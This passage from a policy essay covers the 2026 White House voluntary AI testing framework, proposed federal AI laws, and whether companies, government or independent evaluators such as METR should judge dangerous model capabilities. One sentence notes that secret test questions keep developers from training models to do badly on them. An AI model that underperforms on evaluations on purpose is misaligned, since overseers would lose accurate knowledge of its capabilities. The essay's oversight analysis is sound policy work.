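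On 4 August, representatives of more than ten companies went to the White House to review the voluntary framework. The Chinese news report *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026) says that only the companies at the meeting would get the details. The framework covers closed models but not models that anyone can download. Five Democratic senators had written to ask how the White House was assessing models and why it had restricted Anthropic's. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, called the arrangement "soft compliance" because a company has no real chance to refuse once the White House decides that its model threatens national security.

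The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that a coalition from the left and right wanted it published, and that the White House had largely left open-source developers out of its preview. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called the result a "de facto" licensing system. It was unclear which models the framework covered, or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with other governments. Such a ban could affect Britain's AI Security Institute, whose tests gave the public some independent evidence about Mythos Preview.

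The government has a good reason to keep the test questions secret, since a developer could train a model to do badly on them. But it could publish the deadlines, the appeals process and the rules for choosing partners without revealing any of the questions.

Congress has considered replacing this arrangement with a law. A bipartisan House draft in June would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators wanted to impose a legal duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state laws. A federal law like that could give officials more power over releases but leave the public with less information if it cancelled the reports that SB 53 and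 the RAISE Act require without replacing them.

### Company, government or independent evaluator?

| Who decides | What they know | What they stand to gain |
|---|---|---|
| The company | Most about the model, but much less about the hospitals and banks it will affect | Customers, investors and a lead over rivals |
| The government | Secret intelligence and weak points in national infrastructure, but little about the model without the company's help | Safety for the public, less blame if something goes wrong, and perhaps first use of the capability |
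| An independent evaluator | How several companies compare, as far as they allow it to look | A reputation for accuracy, and further invitations |

Wildeford complains that AI companies "do the homework and grade the homework". They have reasons to announce impressive results early and delay embarrassing ones. They also disagree about rules, and each tends to favour rules that suit it. According to 高, OpenAI wants one federal standard in place of state laws, while Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, which favour downloadable models, oppose early limits on models themselves. Anthropic is a partial exception, since it supports mandatory tests and a government power to block releases, including its own.

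Government officials can make a company answer their questions, and voters can remove the politicians who appoint those officials. But the government may delay too much, because people will blame it more readily for an attack it could have prevented than for a useful tool that arrived a month late. It may also want a capability for itself, which is one reason outsiders distrusted the NSA's warning in December.

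An evaluator such as METR does not sell models. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let it use their most capable internal models for a joint assessment, so it could make comparisons that no single company could. But METR depends on companies for access and, as its study of Anthropic showed, for permission to publish its evidence, which gives it a reason to avoid criticizing them harshly. The administration considered setting up an industry self-regulatory body, but The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reports that the plan stalled. A body run by the companies would probably get good access but have the same conflict of interest as its members.

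Dividing these decisions would be safer than leaving them all to the company, an evaluator or the government. A law could set the date by which a company has to report a dangerous capability, so that the company couldn't choose a convenient moment. An evaluator with a legal right of access could check the report and publish its own conclusion. The government could hold back details that would help attackers, but only for a stated reason and a limited time, as in coordinated vulnerability disclosure.

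Under those rules, Anthropic might have told officials in March 2026 that Mythos could turn browser flaws into working attacks. An evaluator could have confirmed this, and hospitals could have learned that such a model existed while the flaws stayed secret. But the evaluator would need far more staff than METR has had. METR's study of Anthropic took 11 weeks, almost as long as the 90 days between reports, and covered only one company.
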